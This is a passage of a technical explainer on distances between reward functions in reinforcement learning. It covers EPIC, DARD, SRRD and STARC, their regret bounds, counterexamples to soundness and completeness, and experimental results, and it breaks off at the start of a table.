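The range has its own weakness because it depends on the worst available policy, however unlikely the agent is to follow it. Suppose we add a fourth outcome worth −99 under both the true and the compressed values. The agent still picks the second outcome and loses 0.1, but the range grows from 1 to 100 and the normalized regret falls from 0.1 to 0.001. The lower figure makes sense if the fourth outcome is a real danger that the compressed goal helps the agent avoid. If every plausible version of the goal would avoid it anyway, the lower figure makes the error look a hundred times less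 serious.

Normalized regret also leaves out how much is at stake. When the best and worst policies differ only slightly in value, an agent can have a normalized regret of 1 and lose almost nothing. An agent deciding whether a shorter goal is worth the storage it saves has to multiply the normalized regret by that difference in value to recover the actual loss.

### One environment at a time

Both definitions refer to returns, so they apply to a particular set of transition probabilities and a particular discount factor. The raffle shows that this restriction is unavoidable. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for every ticket, and another gives −593 for a winning ticket and 7 for a losing one. When 1% of tickets win, the two rank all policies the same way, so the worst-case regret between them is zero and a complete distance must be zero too. When 2% win, the first favours buying a ticket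 and the second favours keeping the money, so a sound distance must be positive. A distance that doesn't depend on the transition probabilities has the same value in both raffles, so it can't be complete in the first and sound in the second.

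## EPIC: comparing reward functions without knowing the environment

An agent may have to compress its goal before it knows where it will act. Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) for such cases. It needs the two reward functions and the discount factor but no transition probabilities. It removes potential shaping from each reward function and then measures how closely the results correlate.

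### Removing the shaping

Canonicalization replaces each reward function with a standard representative, so that two functions that differ only by shaping become identical. EPIC does this with averages over random steps. Let S and S' be states drawn independently from some distribution D_S, and let A be an action drawn from a distribution D_A. The canonical form of R is

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

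The first two terms in the brackets are the average rewards for leaving s' and for leaving s when the action and the next state are random. The last term is the average reward over all steps.

Suppose somebody shapes R with a potential Φ whose average under D_S is m. Each part of the formula then changes as follows:

| Part of the canonical form | Added by shaping |
|---|---|
| R(s, a, s') | γΦ(s') − Φ(s) |
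| γE[R(s', A, S')] | γ²m − γΦ(s') |
| −E[R(s, A, S')] | Φ(s) − γm |
| −γE[R(S, A, S')] | γm − γ²m |

The additions sum to zero because the average for leaving s' cancels the potential of s', the average for leaving s cancels the potential of s, and the overall average cancels the remaining constants.

In the earlier two-state example, R₁ gives 1 for a step that ends in y, and R₂ is R₁ shaped with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10. With D_S and D_A uniform, the average reward under R₁ is 0.5 from either state. The canonical form of R₁ is therefore R₁ + 0.45 − 0.5 − 0.45, which is 0.5 for a step that ends in y and −0.5 for one that ends in x.

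Under R₂, the average reward is 5 for transitions that start in x, −5 for those that start in y and 0 overall. Moving from x to y has a canonical reward of 10 − 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, and staying in y has 0 − 4.5 + 5 = 0.5. Staying in x has 0 + 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, and moving from y to x has −10 + 4.5 + 5 = −0.5. The two canonical forms are the same, although the original lists of rewards were 13.5 apart.

Canonicalization just subtracted the average from R₁, because R₁ depends only on the state in which a step ends. *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States* (2026) uses a similar shortcut for rewards that depend only on states, calculating EPIC directly from the correlation between the original rewards.

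The choice of D_S and D_A affects how much an error in one transition's reward changes the canonicalized rewards of other transitions. With 10 states, 4 actions, uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, an error of 1 on a single transition changes the shaping that canonicalization applies to any transition by at most about 0.027. If D_S and D_A favoured a few states and actions, an error there would have a larger effect, so Gleave and colleagues recommend broad distributions.

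The averages also include transitions that can't happen, such as choosing to stay in x and ending up in y. Gleave and colleagues include them because they may be possible in another environment. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that a learned reward function can be inaccurate on transitions unlike those in its training data.

### Measuring the correlation

The second step compares the canonical forms on transitions drawn from a coverage distribution. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between C(R) and C(R̂) on those transitions, the EPIC distance is

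d(R, R̂) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Multiplying either reward function by a positive constant doesn't change ρ, so EPIC ignores scale as well as shaping. The distance is 0 when the canonical forms correlate perfectly, 1 when they are exact opposites, and √0.5, or about 0.71, when they are uncorrelated. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a distance of 0.7 for unrelated reward functions, so a value that high doesn't indicate partial agreement.

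Geometrically, when the canonical rewards average zero under the coverage distribution, ρ is the cosine of the angle θ between them, and d equals sin(θ/2). The inner product that defines this angle weights each transition by its probability.

The choice among three outcomes worth (1, 0.9, 0) has one state and three actions, and canonicalization subtracts the average. With equal weight on each action, the EPIC distance from the true reward is about 0.09 for the compressed version (0.9, 1, 0) and about 0.46 for (1, 0, 0). The worst acceptable switches under these versions lose 0.19 and 0.9, each roughly twice the distance. EPIC works well here partly because every transition is possible.

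In larger environments, the distance has to be estimated from a sample of transitions to compare and a sample of states and actions for the averages. Each transition requires an average over the whole second sample. With 32,768 items in each sample, this takes about a billion evaluations of the reward function, and with 4,096 it takes about 17 million. That many evaluations is a problem for an agent that is simplifying its goal because the full one is slow to evaluate.

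### Two alternatives

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two other distances they devised. One of them, Nearest Point in Equivalence Class (NPEC), searches for the rescaled and shaped version of one reward function that best fits the other, then measures the remaining error. NPEC rescales only the first function, because rescaling both would always bring the distance down to zero. It then divides the error by the error that would remain if the first function were zero everywhere.

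NPEC can depend on which reward function comes first. Suppose there are two states that each lead only to themselves, and there is no discounting. One reward function gives (0, 2) and the other gives (1, 1). Scaling the first by one half gives (0, 1), which has an average error of 0.5 against (1, 1). No scaling of the second has an average error below 1 against (0, 2). NPEC divides these errors by the error of a zero function, which is 1 in both cases, so it is 0.5 in one direction and 1 in the other.

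Episode Return Correlation (ERC) applies the Pearson distance to the total returns of sampled episodes. It is easy to calculate, but shaping can change it without changing the goal if episodes can start in different states, because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return. Giving one starting state a huge potential under both reward functions makes their returns rise and fall together, which pushes ERC towards 0. Using opposite potentials pushes it towards 1.

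Both weaknesses appeared in a task where an agent moves along a line towards a target. One reward function gave 1 near the target, and the other added shaping for getting closer. EPIC put them less than 0.001 apart, while NPEC gave 0.58 because its numerical search failed to find the best fit, and ERC gave 0.56 because the starting position varied. A quick version of EPIC made 25 comparisons in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than 0.023. NPEC took more than eight hours and had intervals up to 0.32 wide.

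ERC did better than EPIC in one respect on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. EPIC put every running reward about 0.71 from every backflipping reward, but ERC gave lower distances when both rewarded movement in the same direction.

### The bound on regret

EPIC comes with a limit on how much an agent can lose. As in the earlier bound for average error, π* and π̂ are the best policies under R and R̂, and at each step neither makes any transition with more than K times its probability in the coverage distribution. Gleave and colleagues prove that

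J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 16K‖R‖₂ · d(R, R̂)/(1 − γ)

The norm ‖R‖₂ here is the square root of the average squared reward under the coverage distribution. The L2 norm used earlier sums the squares instead of averaging them, so it grows with the number of transitions. If all rewards lie between −1 and 1, the averaged norm is at most 1.

The proof first divides each canonical form by its norm. The root-mean-square difference between the results is 2d, so the average absolute difference is at most 2d. The earlier bound for average error then limits the regret under the rescaled rewards to 2K/(1 − γ) times 2d. Multiplying by the norm of C(R) returns this bound to the original scale. That norm is at most 4‖R‖₂, because the canonical form is a sum of four terms that each have a norm of at most ‖R‖₂. The constants 2, 2 and 4 multiply to give the 16.

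Consider an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and γ = 0.9. There are 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 transitions, so a uniform coverage distribution gives each a probability of 1/400. An optimal policy may make one particular transition with certainty at some step, so K can be as high as 400. The bound is then

16 × 400 × 1 × d/0.1 = 64,000d

Returns in this environment lie between −10 and 10, so two policies' returns can differ by at most 20. The bound is therefore informative only when d is below about 0.0003, which requires a correlation above about 0.9999998 between the canonical forms.

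The bound is weak partly because its proof uses a factor of 4 for the most that canonicalization can increase the norm. Under a uniform distribution, the factor is at most √(1 + γ²), or about 1.35, because canonicalization removes the part of the reward that depends only on the starting state and adds γ times the same part for the next state. Using this factor lowers the bound to about 21,500d, which is still uninformative unless d is below about 0.0009.

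Most of the remaining weakness comes from K, which would be smaller if the coverage distribution resembled the behaviour of π* and π̂. But finding those policies requires the training that EPIC is meant to avoid. Even with K = 1, its lowest possible value, the original bound would be 160d, which would be uninformative for distances above 0.125.

The bound also depends on shaping, although the distance doesn't. In the two-state example with uniform coverage, the bound is ten times looser for R₂ than for R₁. Stopping the proof one step earlier gives a bound with the norm of the canonical form in place of 4‖R‖₂. That norm is 0.5 for both rewards, so the difference disappears.

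In continuous environments, a policy may visit a set of transitions that has zero probability under the coverage distribution, so no finite K would work. Gleave and colleagues instead assume that rewards change gradually between nearby transitions. Their bound includes a term for how far the policies' transitions are from the coverage distribution, and this term doesn't shrink when d does. They prove separately that regret still approaches zero as d does, provided the coverage distribution gives every transition at least some minimum density.

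### Experiments in grids and mazes

EPIC can detect differences that training an agent would miss. In the earlier grid with the cliff, the two reward functions that Gleave and colleagues call Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85. Two other reward functions in the same grid look different but differ only by scaling and shaping, so their distance is 0.

The main test used PointMaze, the simulated maze described earlier. Gleave and colleagues learned four reward functions from data generated with the true reward. They fitted one to reward labels and another to comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. They learned the other two from expert demonstrations; one depended on states alone and the other on states and actions. The test also included Mirage, the reward function with a false goal behind the wall.

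They calculated each distance from the true reward with three coverage distributions, taken from an agent that acted at random, an expert, and one that switched between the two. They then trained nine policies on each reward function and averaged the true returns, both in the original maze and in a version with the wall in a different place:

| Reward function | d, random | d, expert | d, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
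|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Fitted to labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Demonstrations, states | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | < 0.001 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

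Agents trained on the two learned reward functions with distances of at most 0.1 did well, while those trained on the two with distances of at least 0.4 did badly. The pattern also held in the new maze, although all the distances were computed in the original one. This is useful because a policy trained in the original maze runs into the wall in the new one. Gleave and colleagues also found that distance and regret rose and fell together while the reward functions were still being learned.

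The distances were less informative within each group. The function fitted to comparisons was at least about twice as far from the true reward as the one fitted to labels, but agents trained on it did better in the new maze. They also did better there than agents trained on the true reward, presumably because of differences in training. The experiment compared four learned functions in two clearly separated groups, so it shows that EPIC can distinguish a good reward function from a bad one, but not that it can rank two good ones.

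For the learned functions, EPIC was not very sensitive to the coverage distribution. Each distance varied by less than a factor of two, and the order stayed the same. When the agent acted at random, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only function as for the function fitted to comparisons. This ratio fell to 2 when the agent acted as an expert. For ERC, it fell from 22 to 1.5.

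Mirage was the exception. With random coverage, its distance from the true reward was less than half that of the function fitted to labels, even though agents trained on it did about as badly as any in the table. With expert coverage, EPIC couldn't distinguish it from the true reward. Random agents rarely reach the false goal and experts have no reason to go there, so the difference showed up only with the mixture. Agents trained on Mirage head for the false goal, so K is large for random and expert coverage.

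Coverage can also make a good reward function look bad. When Gleave and colleagues confined a random agent to a tiny square away from the goal, the distance of the function fitted to labels rose to 0.705, about the same as for unrelated rewards, while Mirage's distance was less than 0.001.

### Why EPIC is neither sound nor complete

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete in any environment, even with broad coverage. They extend the original regret bound, which covered only switches between optimal policies, to all switches that look acceptable under R̂. But both bounds are relative to the norm of the true reward, and soundness requires a bound relative to the range of returns. The norm can be much larger than the range because it includes rewards for transitions that never happen.

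The two-state environment shows how this can hide a complete reversal of the goal. Both actions always succeed, but the two reward functions also give values for failed actions:

| Transition | R | R̂ |
|---|---|---|
| Action succeeds, ends in y | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Action succeeds, ends in x | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Stay fails | 1 | 1 |
| Move fails | −1 | −1 |

An agent that optimizes R goes to y and stays there, while one that optimizes R̂ goes to x and stays there. The second policy is the worst possible under R, so its normalized regret is 1. The rewards from each state average zero, so canonicalization with uniform distributions changes nothing. R and R̂ assign the same values to failed actions, and these values dominate the correlation. The correlation is about 0.9998, so the EPIC distance is only 0.01.

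Replacing 0.01 with a smaller number brings the distance arbitrarily close to zero, while the normalized regret stays at 1, so no constant U can satisfy the definition of soundness. The regret bound still holds, since the agent loses 0.2 and the bound is about 9. But the loss needn't be small in absolute terms, because multiplying all the rewards by 100 raises it to 20 and leaves the distance at 0.01.

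Restricting the coverage distribution to the four transitions that can happen works for this pair but not in general, because the averages in the canonical form still include failed actions. For this pair, the canonical rewards on the possible transitions are exact opposites, so the distance becomes 1. Now suppose that a failed action gives 1 from x and −1 from y under both reward functions, with the other rewards unchanged. The averages then add the same large shaping to both functions, and the distance is about 0.011 even though the comparison uses only possible transitions.

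In this case, the published regret bound fails too. With four equally likely transitions, K is 4 and ‖R‖₂ is 0.01, so the bound allows a loss of about 0.07, but the agent loses 0.2. The proof assumes that the coverage distribution draws the state, action and next state independently from D_S, D_A and D_S. Skalse and colleagues point out that the definition of EPIC allows other coverage distributions, for which some of its theoretical results do not hold. The grid and maze experiments both used coverage distributions without this independence.

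EPIC can also exaggerate differences. Suppose that R gives 1 for choosing to stay in x and ending in x, and 0.1 for choosing to stay in x and ending in y. R̂ swaps these two values, and both functions give 0 for everything else. Whatever the transition probabilities, only choosing to stay in x has a positive expected reward, so both functions rank policies by the discounted number of times they make that choice. Yet with uniform distributions, the EPIC distance between R and R̂ is about 0.70, roughly the same as between unrelated functions. Skalse and colleagues use a pair of this kind to prove that EPIC isn't complete.

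These examples show what can happen but may not be typical. In randomly generated environments, Skalse and colleagues found a correlation of 0.778 between EPIC and regret.

### When the environment is unknown

EPIC's treatment of failed actions makes more sense if the agent doesn't know whether its actions will succeed. Suppose each action in the table above fails 10% of the time. The best policy under both R and R̂ is then to choose "stay" in every state, because the reward of 1 when staying fails outweighs the small difference between x and y. R and R̂ are opposite goals when actions always succeed, but they lead to the same behaviour when actions occasionally fail, so a single distance can't be accurate for both environments.

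Gleave and colleagues make a similar argument about completeness. They acknowledge that EPIC gives no lower bound on regret, and argue that no distance could give one for arbitrary environments. In their example, the next state is random whatever the agent does. If rewards depend only on states, all policies then have the same return, so the regret is zero however different the goals are. The earlier raffle is a similar example for rewards that depend on actions.

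This defence doesn't cover the pair of reward functions that differ only in where the agent ends up after choosing to stay in x. These agree in every environment, so a distance could treat them as equivalent without knowing the transition probabilities.

Skalse and colleagues also doubt that the environment is usually unknown in the relevant sense. Their distances depend on the transition probabilities, but one can estimate some of these distances from sampled transitions, which are always available in reinforcement learning. They suggest judging a reward function for a new environment with transitions from that environment. But an agent that has to compress its goal before it reaches the new environment has no such transitions to sample.

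## DARD and SRRD: comparing reward functions on transitions that can occur

An agent could compress its goal by training a small network to reproduce the true reward on transitions it has already made. EPIC's averages would then include the network's values for impossible transitions, and errors in those values can dominate the comparison. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room, a transition that a learned reward function could assign almost any value. The paper proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to avoid most of these transitions.

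### Using a transition model

DARD has the same two steps as EPIC: it removes potential shaping and then calculates the Pearson distance between the results. The difference lies in the averages that remove the shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')]

EPIC draws next states at random, regardless of the current state, whereas DARD draws random actions and uses a transition model to determine which states they lead to. In DARD, S' can therefore follow s, and S'' can follow s'.

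| Average | Transitions in EPIC | Transitions in DARD |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving s' | From s' to any state | From s' to a state that can follow it |
| Leaving s | From s to any state | From s to a state that can follow it |
| Last term | From any state to any state | From a state that can follow s to a state that can follow s' |

The last term can still include impossible transitions. Suppose an agent moves one step left or right along a line of 100 positions and has just gone from position 5 to position 6. S' is then 4 or 6. S'' is 5 if the agent moves left from 6, and 7 if it moves right. The last term combines each S' with each S'' and the action that leads from 6 to that S''. Both combinations are possible when S' is 6, but when S' is 4, moving left doesn't lead to 5 and moving right doesn't lead to 7. These errors are small compared with EPIC's, whose average for leaving position 5 includes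 jumps to all 100 positions.

DARD needs the last term to finish removing the shaping. The average rewards for leaving s' and s cancel the shaping in the first term but leave γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S'), which only the reward for a step from S' to S'' can cancel. The cancellation works with any transition model, so errors in the model can't create a distance between two reward functions that differ only by shaping.

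### Bouncing Balls and Reacher

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* tests DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers a ball to a goal while avoiding other balls that move at random. EPIC pairs unrelated states, which creates transitions where every ball jumps to a new place at once. In Reacher, a robot arm must move its tip to a target.

The experimenters wrote two reward functions by hand. One was the true reward with shaping added, and the other was the same except that it gave random noise for impossible transitions. They also trained three. They fitted one to the shaped reward on real transitions, and another to the shaped reward on shuffled transitions like those EPIC uses. The third learned from comparisons between stretches of behaviour. They then trained policies on each function and measured the true return, averaging over five repetitions.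 The distances from the true reward below use transitions from an agent that acted at random:

| Reward function | EPIC, Balls | DARD, Balls | Return, Balls | EPIC, Reacher | DARD, Reacher | Return, Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped, with noise | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Fitted, shuffled transitions | 0.014 | 0.012 | 11.9 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 80.4 |
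| Fitted, real transitions | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, agents trained on the function fitted to real transitions did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. EPIC puts this function 0.690 from the true reward, about as far as an unrelated one, while DARD gives 0.028. Fitting the function to shuffled transitions instead lowers the EPIC distance to 0.014, so the large distance comes from the function's values on impossible transitions. However, the experimenters chose inputs for the fitted network that would make it fail on such transitions, including squared distances between successive states. The gap between EPIC and DARD is smaller in Reacher, where the network received the plain states and action.

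In Reacher, agents earned 32.8 when trained on the reward function learned from comparisons and 82.3 when trained on the one fitted to real transitions. EPIC nevertheless puts the first function slightly closer to the true reward. The difference between the two EPIC distances is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so EPIC may have failed to distinguish the functions. DARD ranks them correctly, with a difference almost five times the standard error.

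The order in which DARD ranks reward functions is more informative than the size of the distances. In Reacher, a distance of 0.064 accompanied a 60% drop in return, while in Bouncing Balls a distance of 0.110 accompanied a drop of about 10% from the shaped reward's return. When the Reacher transitions came from an expert instead, the distance of the reward function fitted to real transitions rose from 0.050 to 0.184, although agents trained on that function did well.

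A further test in Reacher used 128 random combinations of three rewards, for being near the target, making small movements and reaching the target. Agents trained on functions with a small DARD distance from the true reward generally earned high returns. Some exceptions arose because a few functions close to the true reward gave useful feedback so rarely that the agents needed more time to learn.

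The distances in the table rely on the real simulator for Reacher and, for Bouncing Balls, on a simple model in which every ball keeps its velocity. Replacing these with neural networks that predict the next state changed the distances by at most about 0.003, except with expert transitions in Reacher, where the distance fell from 0.184 to 0.143. The expert keeps the arm close to the edge of the region that counts as reaching the target, where a tiny movement determines the reward. The network tended to predict movements that were too large, which put the arm clearly outside the region, where rewards are easier to get right.

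A learned model can also miss rare events. If a model of driving never predicts a collision, the DARD distance between two reward functions that differ only on collisions may be zero, unless the comparison data include collisions.

### Smooth rewards and short time steps

DARD works poorly when every action available to the agent leads to nearly the same reward. If the reward is a function f of the current state alone, EPIC's canonical form is γ times the difference between f(s') and the average of f over all states. DARD's is γ times the difference between f(s') and the average of f over the states that can follow s. For example, if the agent moves a centimetre per step in a maze a metre wide, and f is minus the distance to the goal in metres, EPIC compares differences of up to about 1, while DARD compares differences of about 0.01. Errors of 0.01 in a learned reward could therefore dominate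 the DARD distance, though they would barely affect the EPIC distance.

In PointMaze, the simulated maze from the EPIC experiments, DARD gave a distance of 0.195 between the true reward and a reward function fitted to it, while EPIC gave 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced the distances to 0.016 for DARD and 0.006 for EPIC. The Reacher experiment avoided this problem because the experimenters had already lengthened its time steps and added a bonus for reaching the target.

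### Missing guarantees

Skalse and colleagues point out that DARD has no regret bound. They also object to its last term, which depends on s and s' jointly. Potential shaping can only add one number for s and another for s', so the transformed reward function may not express the same goal as the original. Applying the transformation a second time may change the function again.

DARD isn't complete. A counterexample is an environment with three states where, whatever the agent does, it goes from the first state to the second, then to the third and back to the first. Two reward functions both give 0 for every transition that can happen. For impossible transitions, one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. All policies are equally good under each function, so a complete distance would be zero. With uniform distributions and γ = 0.9, the DARD distance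 is about 0.998.

This proof uses a version of DARD that compares the functions on randomly paired states, including impossible transitions. The original definition also allows comparing them only on possible transitions. In the cycle, both transformed functions are zero on all of those transitions, so their correlation is undefined.

The two-state environment from earlier gives a counterexample even if we compare only possible transitions. R gives 0.01 for ending in y and −0.01 for ending in x, and would give 1 for a failed action from x and −1 for one from y. The averages for leaving s and s' are zero, but half the transitions in DARD's last average are failed actions. That average is −0.5 when the step ends in x and 0.5 when it ends in y. The transformed reward is therefore −0.01 + 0.45 = 0.44 for ending in x and −0.44 for ending in y, so it favours x even though R favours y.

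Reversing the sign of some of the rewards in R then gives misleading distances in both directions:

| Rewards reversed | Transformed reward, ending in x | Transformed reward, ending in y | DARD distance from R | Worst normalized regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful actions | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed actions | −0.46 | 0.46 | 1 | 0 |

DARD is not sound in this environment, because reversing the rewards for successful actions reverses the goal but leaves the distance at 0. It is also not complete, because reversing the rewards for failed actions gives a distance of 1 even though it changes nothing that can happen. Multiplying every reward by a large enough constant makes the lost return arbitrarily large while the distance stays at 0, which confirms a worry that Skalse and colleagues raise about DARD.

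These examples work because the rewards for impossible transitions are much larger than the rewards for possible ones. That can happen with a learned reward function, but DARD uses fewer impossible transitions than EPIC, and they are closer to possible ones. The case for using DARD is therefore strongest for learned rewards in a familiar environment, if the transition model is reliable and nearby transitions have clearly different rewards. In the random environments that Skalse and colleagues generated, where the reward functions weren't learned from data, DARD's correlation with regret was 0.782, barely higher than EPIC's.

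### Samples with missing transitions

Sometimes the agent has only a record of transitions and their rewards, so it can't compute rewards for other transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues use the term transition sparsity when such a sample covers only a minority of transitions. A 10 × 10 grid with four actions has 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that can only step to a neighbouring cell can make at most 400 of them.

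Missing transitions prevent EPIC from removing all the shaping. If half the transitions leaving a state are missing and the estimate still divides by the full number, only half of that state's potential cancels. Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate this with eight states and one action, where every transition has a reward of 1 plus random shaping. The canonical reward should always be 0. Over 1,000 trials, its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of transitions missing and 7.36 with about 77% missing.

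Their alternative is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). It begins with DARD's averages for leaving s and s' and an overall average like EPIC's:

R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄)]

S₁ contains the states that follow s', and S₂ contains those that follow s. S₃ contains every starting state in the sample, and S₄ every next state. If φ₁ is the average potential in S₁, and so on, the shaping that remains is

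γ²φ₁ − γφ₂ + γφ₃ − γ²φ₄

SRRD removes these four pieces with four more averages, in which S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ those that follow S₂:

| Added average | Shaping it cancels | Shaping it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) | γ²φ₁ | γ³φ₅ |
| −γR(S₂, A, S₆) | −γφ₂ | −γ²φ₆ |
| γR(S₃, A, S₆) | γφ₃ | γ²φ₆ |
| −γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) | −γ²φ₄ | −γ³φ₅ |

The pieces in the last column sum to zero. Only two of SRRD's eight terms, those for steps from S₃ to S₆ and from S₄ to S₅, can pair states that the agent never visits one after the other. Some of these steps are still likely to be in the sample, because S₃ includes the states in S₂ and S₄ includes those in S₁.

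None of SRRD's averages depends on both s and s', so it also avoids one of the objections to DARD. If the task never ends, the full reward function is available, and S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution, the transformation only reshapes R and so can't reverse the goal.

Nyanhongo and colleagues prove upper limits on the shaping error that missing transitions can cause. The limit for SRRD is half of DARD's and a third of EPIC's. But these limits are on relative error, which is the leftover shaping divided by the largest value the transformed reward could have. The leftover shaping itself has the same limit for all three distances, and SRRD's relative limit is lower because its longer formula allows larger values. Nyanhongo and colleagues acknowledge that this order may not hold in practice, so the experiments are better evidence.

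### How well SRRD works

The first experiments used a 20 × 20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls. Nyanhongo and colleagues took one sample from a reward function and another from a shaped version of it, so the correct distance was always 0. As the samples grew, SRRD approached 0 fastest, usually followed by DARD and then EPIC. When the agent could only move to neighbouring cells, the samples covered less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than a correlation without canonicalization.

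A second set of experiments tested whether the distances could also separate different reward functions. The task was to identify which agent, or which type of agent or patient, had produced some recorded behaviour. A classifier compared a reward function for that behaviour with labelled examples and chose the most common label among the nearest. In each of seven domains, Nyanhongo and colleagues tried one kind of hand-written reward and three methods of inferring rewards from behaviour. The average accuracies over the four kinds of reward, in per cent, were:

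| Domain | No canonicalization | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 72.9 | 74.0 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| Bouncing Balls | 49.4 | 52.6 | 55.5 | 58.5 |
| Drone combat | 70.0 | 74.8 | 74.2 | 80.7 |
| StarCraft II (strategy game) | 72.5 | 73.7 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge (Atari game) | 67.7 | 70.1 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| Robomimic (robot manipulation) | 81.7 | 84.5 | 82.1 | 87.1 |
| MIMIC-IV (hospital records) | 56.7 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 60.9 |

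SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward, and significantly more accurate than DARD in 24. Its average improvement over the better of the two was modest, about 1.5 to 6 percentage points depending on the domain. The test also measured how well each distance recognizes whose behaviour a reward function describes, which is a different task from predicting how much an agent would lose by optimizing that function.

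The distances themselves call for some caution, because in one of the smaller tests they were large even between reward functions with the same goal. Nyanhongo and colleagues inferred a reward function for an agent crossing a 15 × 15 grid and compared shaped samples of it with each other. The SRRD distances ranged from 0.56 to 0.64, depending on how the agent had explored. Even with every feasible transition included, the distance was about 0.58, not far below the 0.71 expected for unrelated functions. EPIC and DARD gave distances of 0.63 to 0.70.

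SRRD also relies on the two reward functions differing mostly by shaping. When Nyanhongo and colleagues added random noise of up to five times the largest reward, all three distances did about as badly as a correlation without canonicalization. Filling in missing rewards by regression helped when the rewards were simple functions of the state and action, but tended to make the distances worse when the rewards were irregular.

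Nyanhongo and colleagues avoid distances that rely on estimates of a policy's future return because they require a lot of computation, but SRRD does too. With 100 transitions and 100 state-action pairs for the averages, it needs on the order of a million reward values, roughly a hundred times as many as EPIC. Continuous environments also have to be divided into discrete states and actions first.

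SRRD does have a published regret bound, which is twice EPIC's because the formula has eight terms instead of four:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 32K‖R‖₂ · d(R, R̂)/(1 − γ)

The proof assumes that S₃ and S₄ have the same distribution and that all the sets of next states are identical, meaning the agent could reach the same states from everywhere. Under these assumptions, SRRD's formula reduces to EPIC's. The proof doesn't apply to a grid where the agent can only step to a neighbouring cell, because the next states depend on the agent's current cell.

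## STARC: distances that bound regret from above and below

EPIC, DARD and SRRD ignore potential shaping and positive scaling, but not S'-redistribution, so rewards for impossible transitions can still change the distances they give. Jenner, Skalse and Gleave criticized EPIC and DARD in *A General Framework for Reward Function Distances* (2022) for covering only some of the changes that matter, and defined a general class of distances that includes EPIC as a special case. A year later, Skalse and colleagues introduced Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), a family of distances that ignore all three changes. They proved that every distance in the family is sound and complete.

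### Canonicalize, normalize, measure

Every STARC distance starts with a canonicalization function c, which replaces each reward function with a standard representative. The function must be linear and may change a reward function only by potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Two reward functions must get the same representative exactly when they differ only in these two ways. Dividing each representative by its size under some norm n then removes the effect of scale. A representative that is zero everywhere stays as it is. A metric m then measures how far apart the results are. It can be based on any norm or on some other measures, such as the angle between the two results.

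EPIC normalizes and measures in the same way, with a weighted L2 norm for both, and differs only in its canonicalization.

The more practical of the two canonicalizations that Skalse and colleagues propose is value-adjusted levelling (VAL). It needs a policy π, which can be any policy as long as it is the same for every reward function. Write V^π(s) for the expected discounted reward that π earns from state s onwards. The canonical form is

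c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')]

where S' is drawn from the environment's own transition probabilities for action a in state s.

The right side doesn't depend on s', so every next state gets the same number and S'-redistribution makes no difference. Rewards for impossible transitions have no effect because those transitions have zero probability. Shaping has no effect either, because adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the rewards lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s) in every state, and the changes to the three terms cancel. The result is the amount the agent gains by taking action a once and then following π, compared with following π from the start.

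The two-state reward functions R₁ and R₂ express the same goal. If π chooses actions at random, half of all steps under R₁ earn 1, so V^π is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in both states. VAL subtracts 5 and adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which lowers every reward by 0.5. Under R₂, V^π is 5 in x and −5 in y, so the reward for moving from x to y becomes 10 − 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. In the order used earlier (stay and move in x, then stay and move in y), both reward functions become (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so the distance between them is zero.

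The other canonicalization picks the version of the reward function with the smallest L2 norm. The versions that differ only by shaping and S'-redistribution form a flat set, and exactly one point in that set is closest to zero. Skalse and colleagues regard this form as convenient for proofs but hard to compute, whereas VAL can be estimated even in large environments.

The same goal can look quite different in different canonical forms. These are the values for R₁ and R₂ on the transitions that can happen:

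| State and action | VAL, random policy | VAL, always stay | Smallest L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
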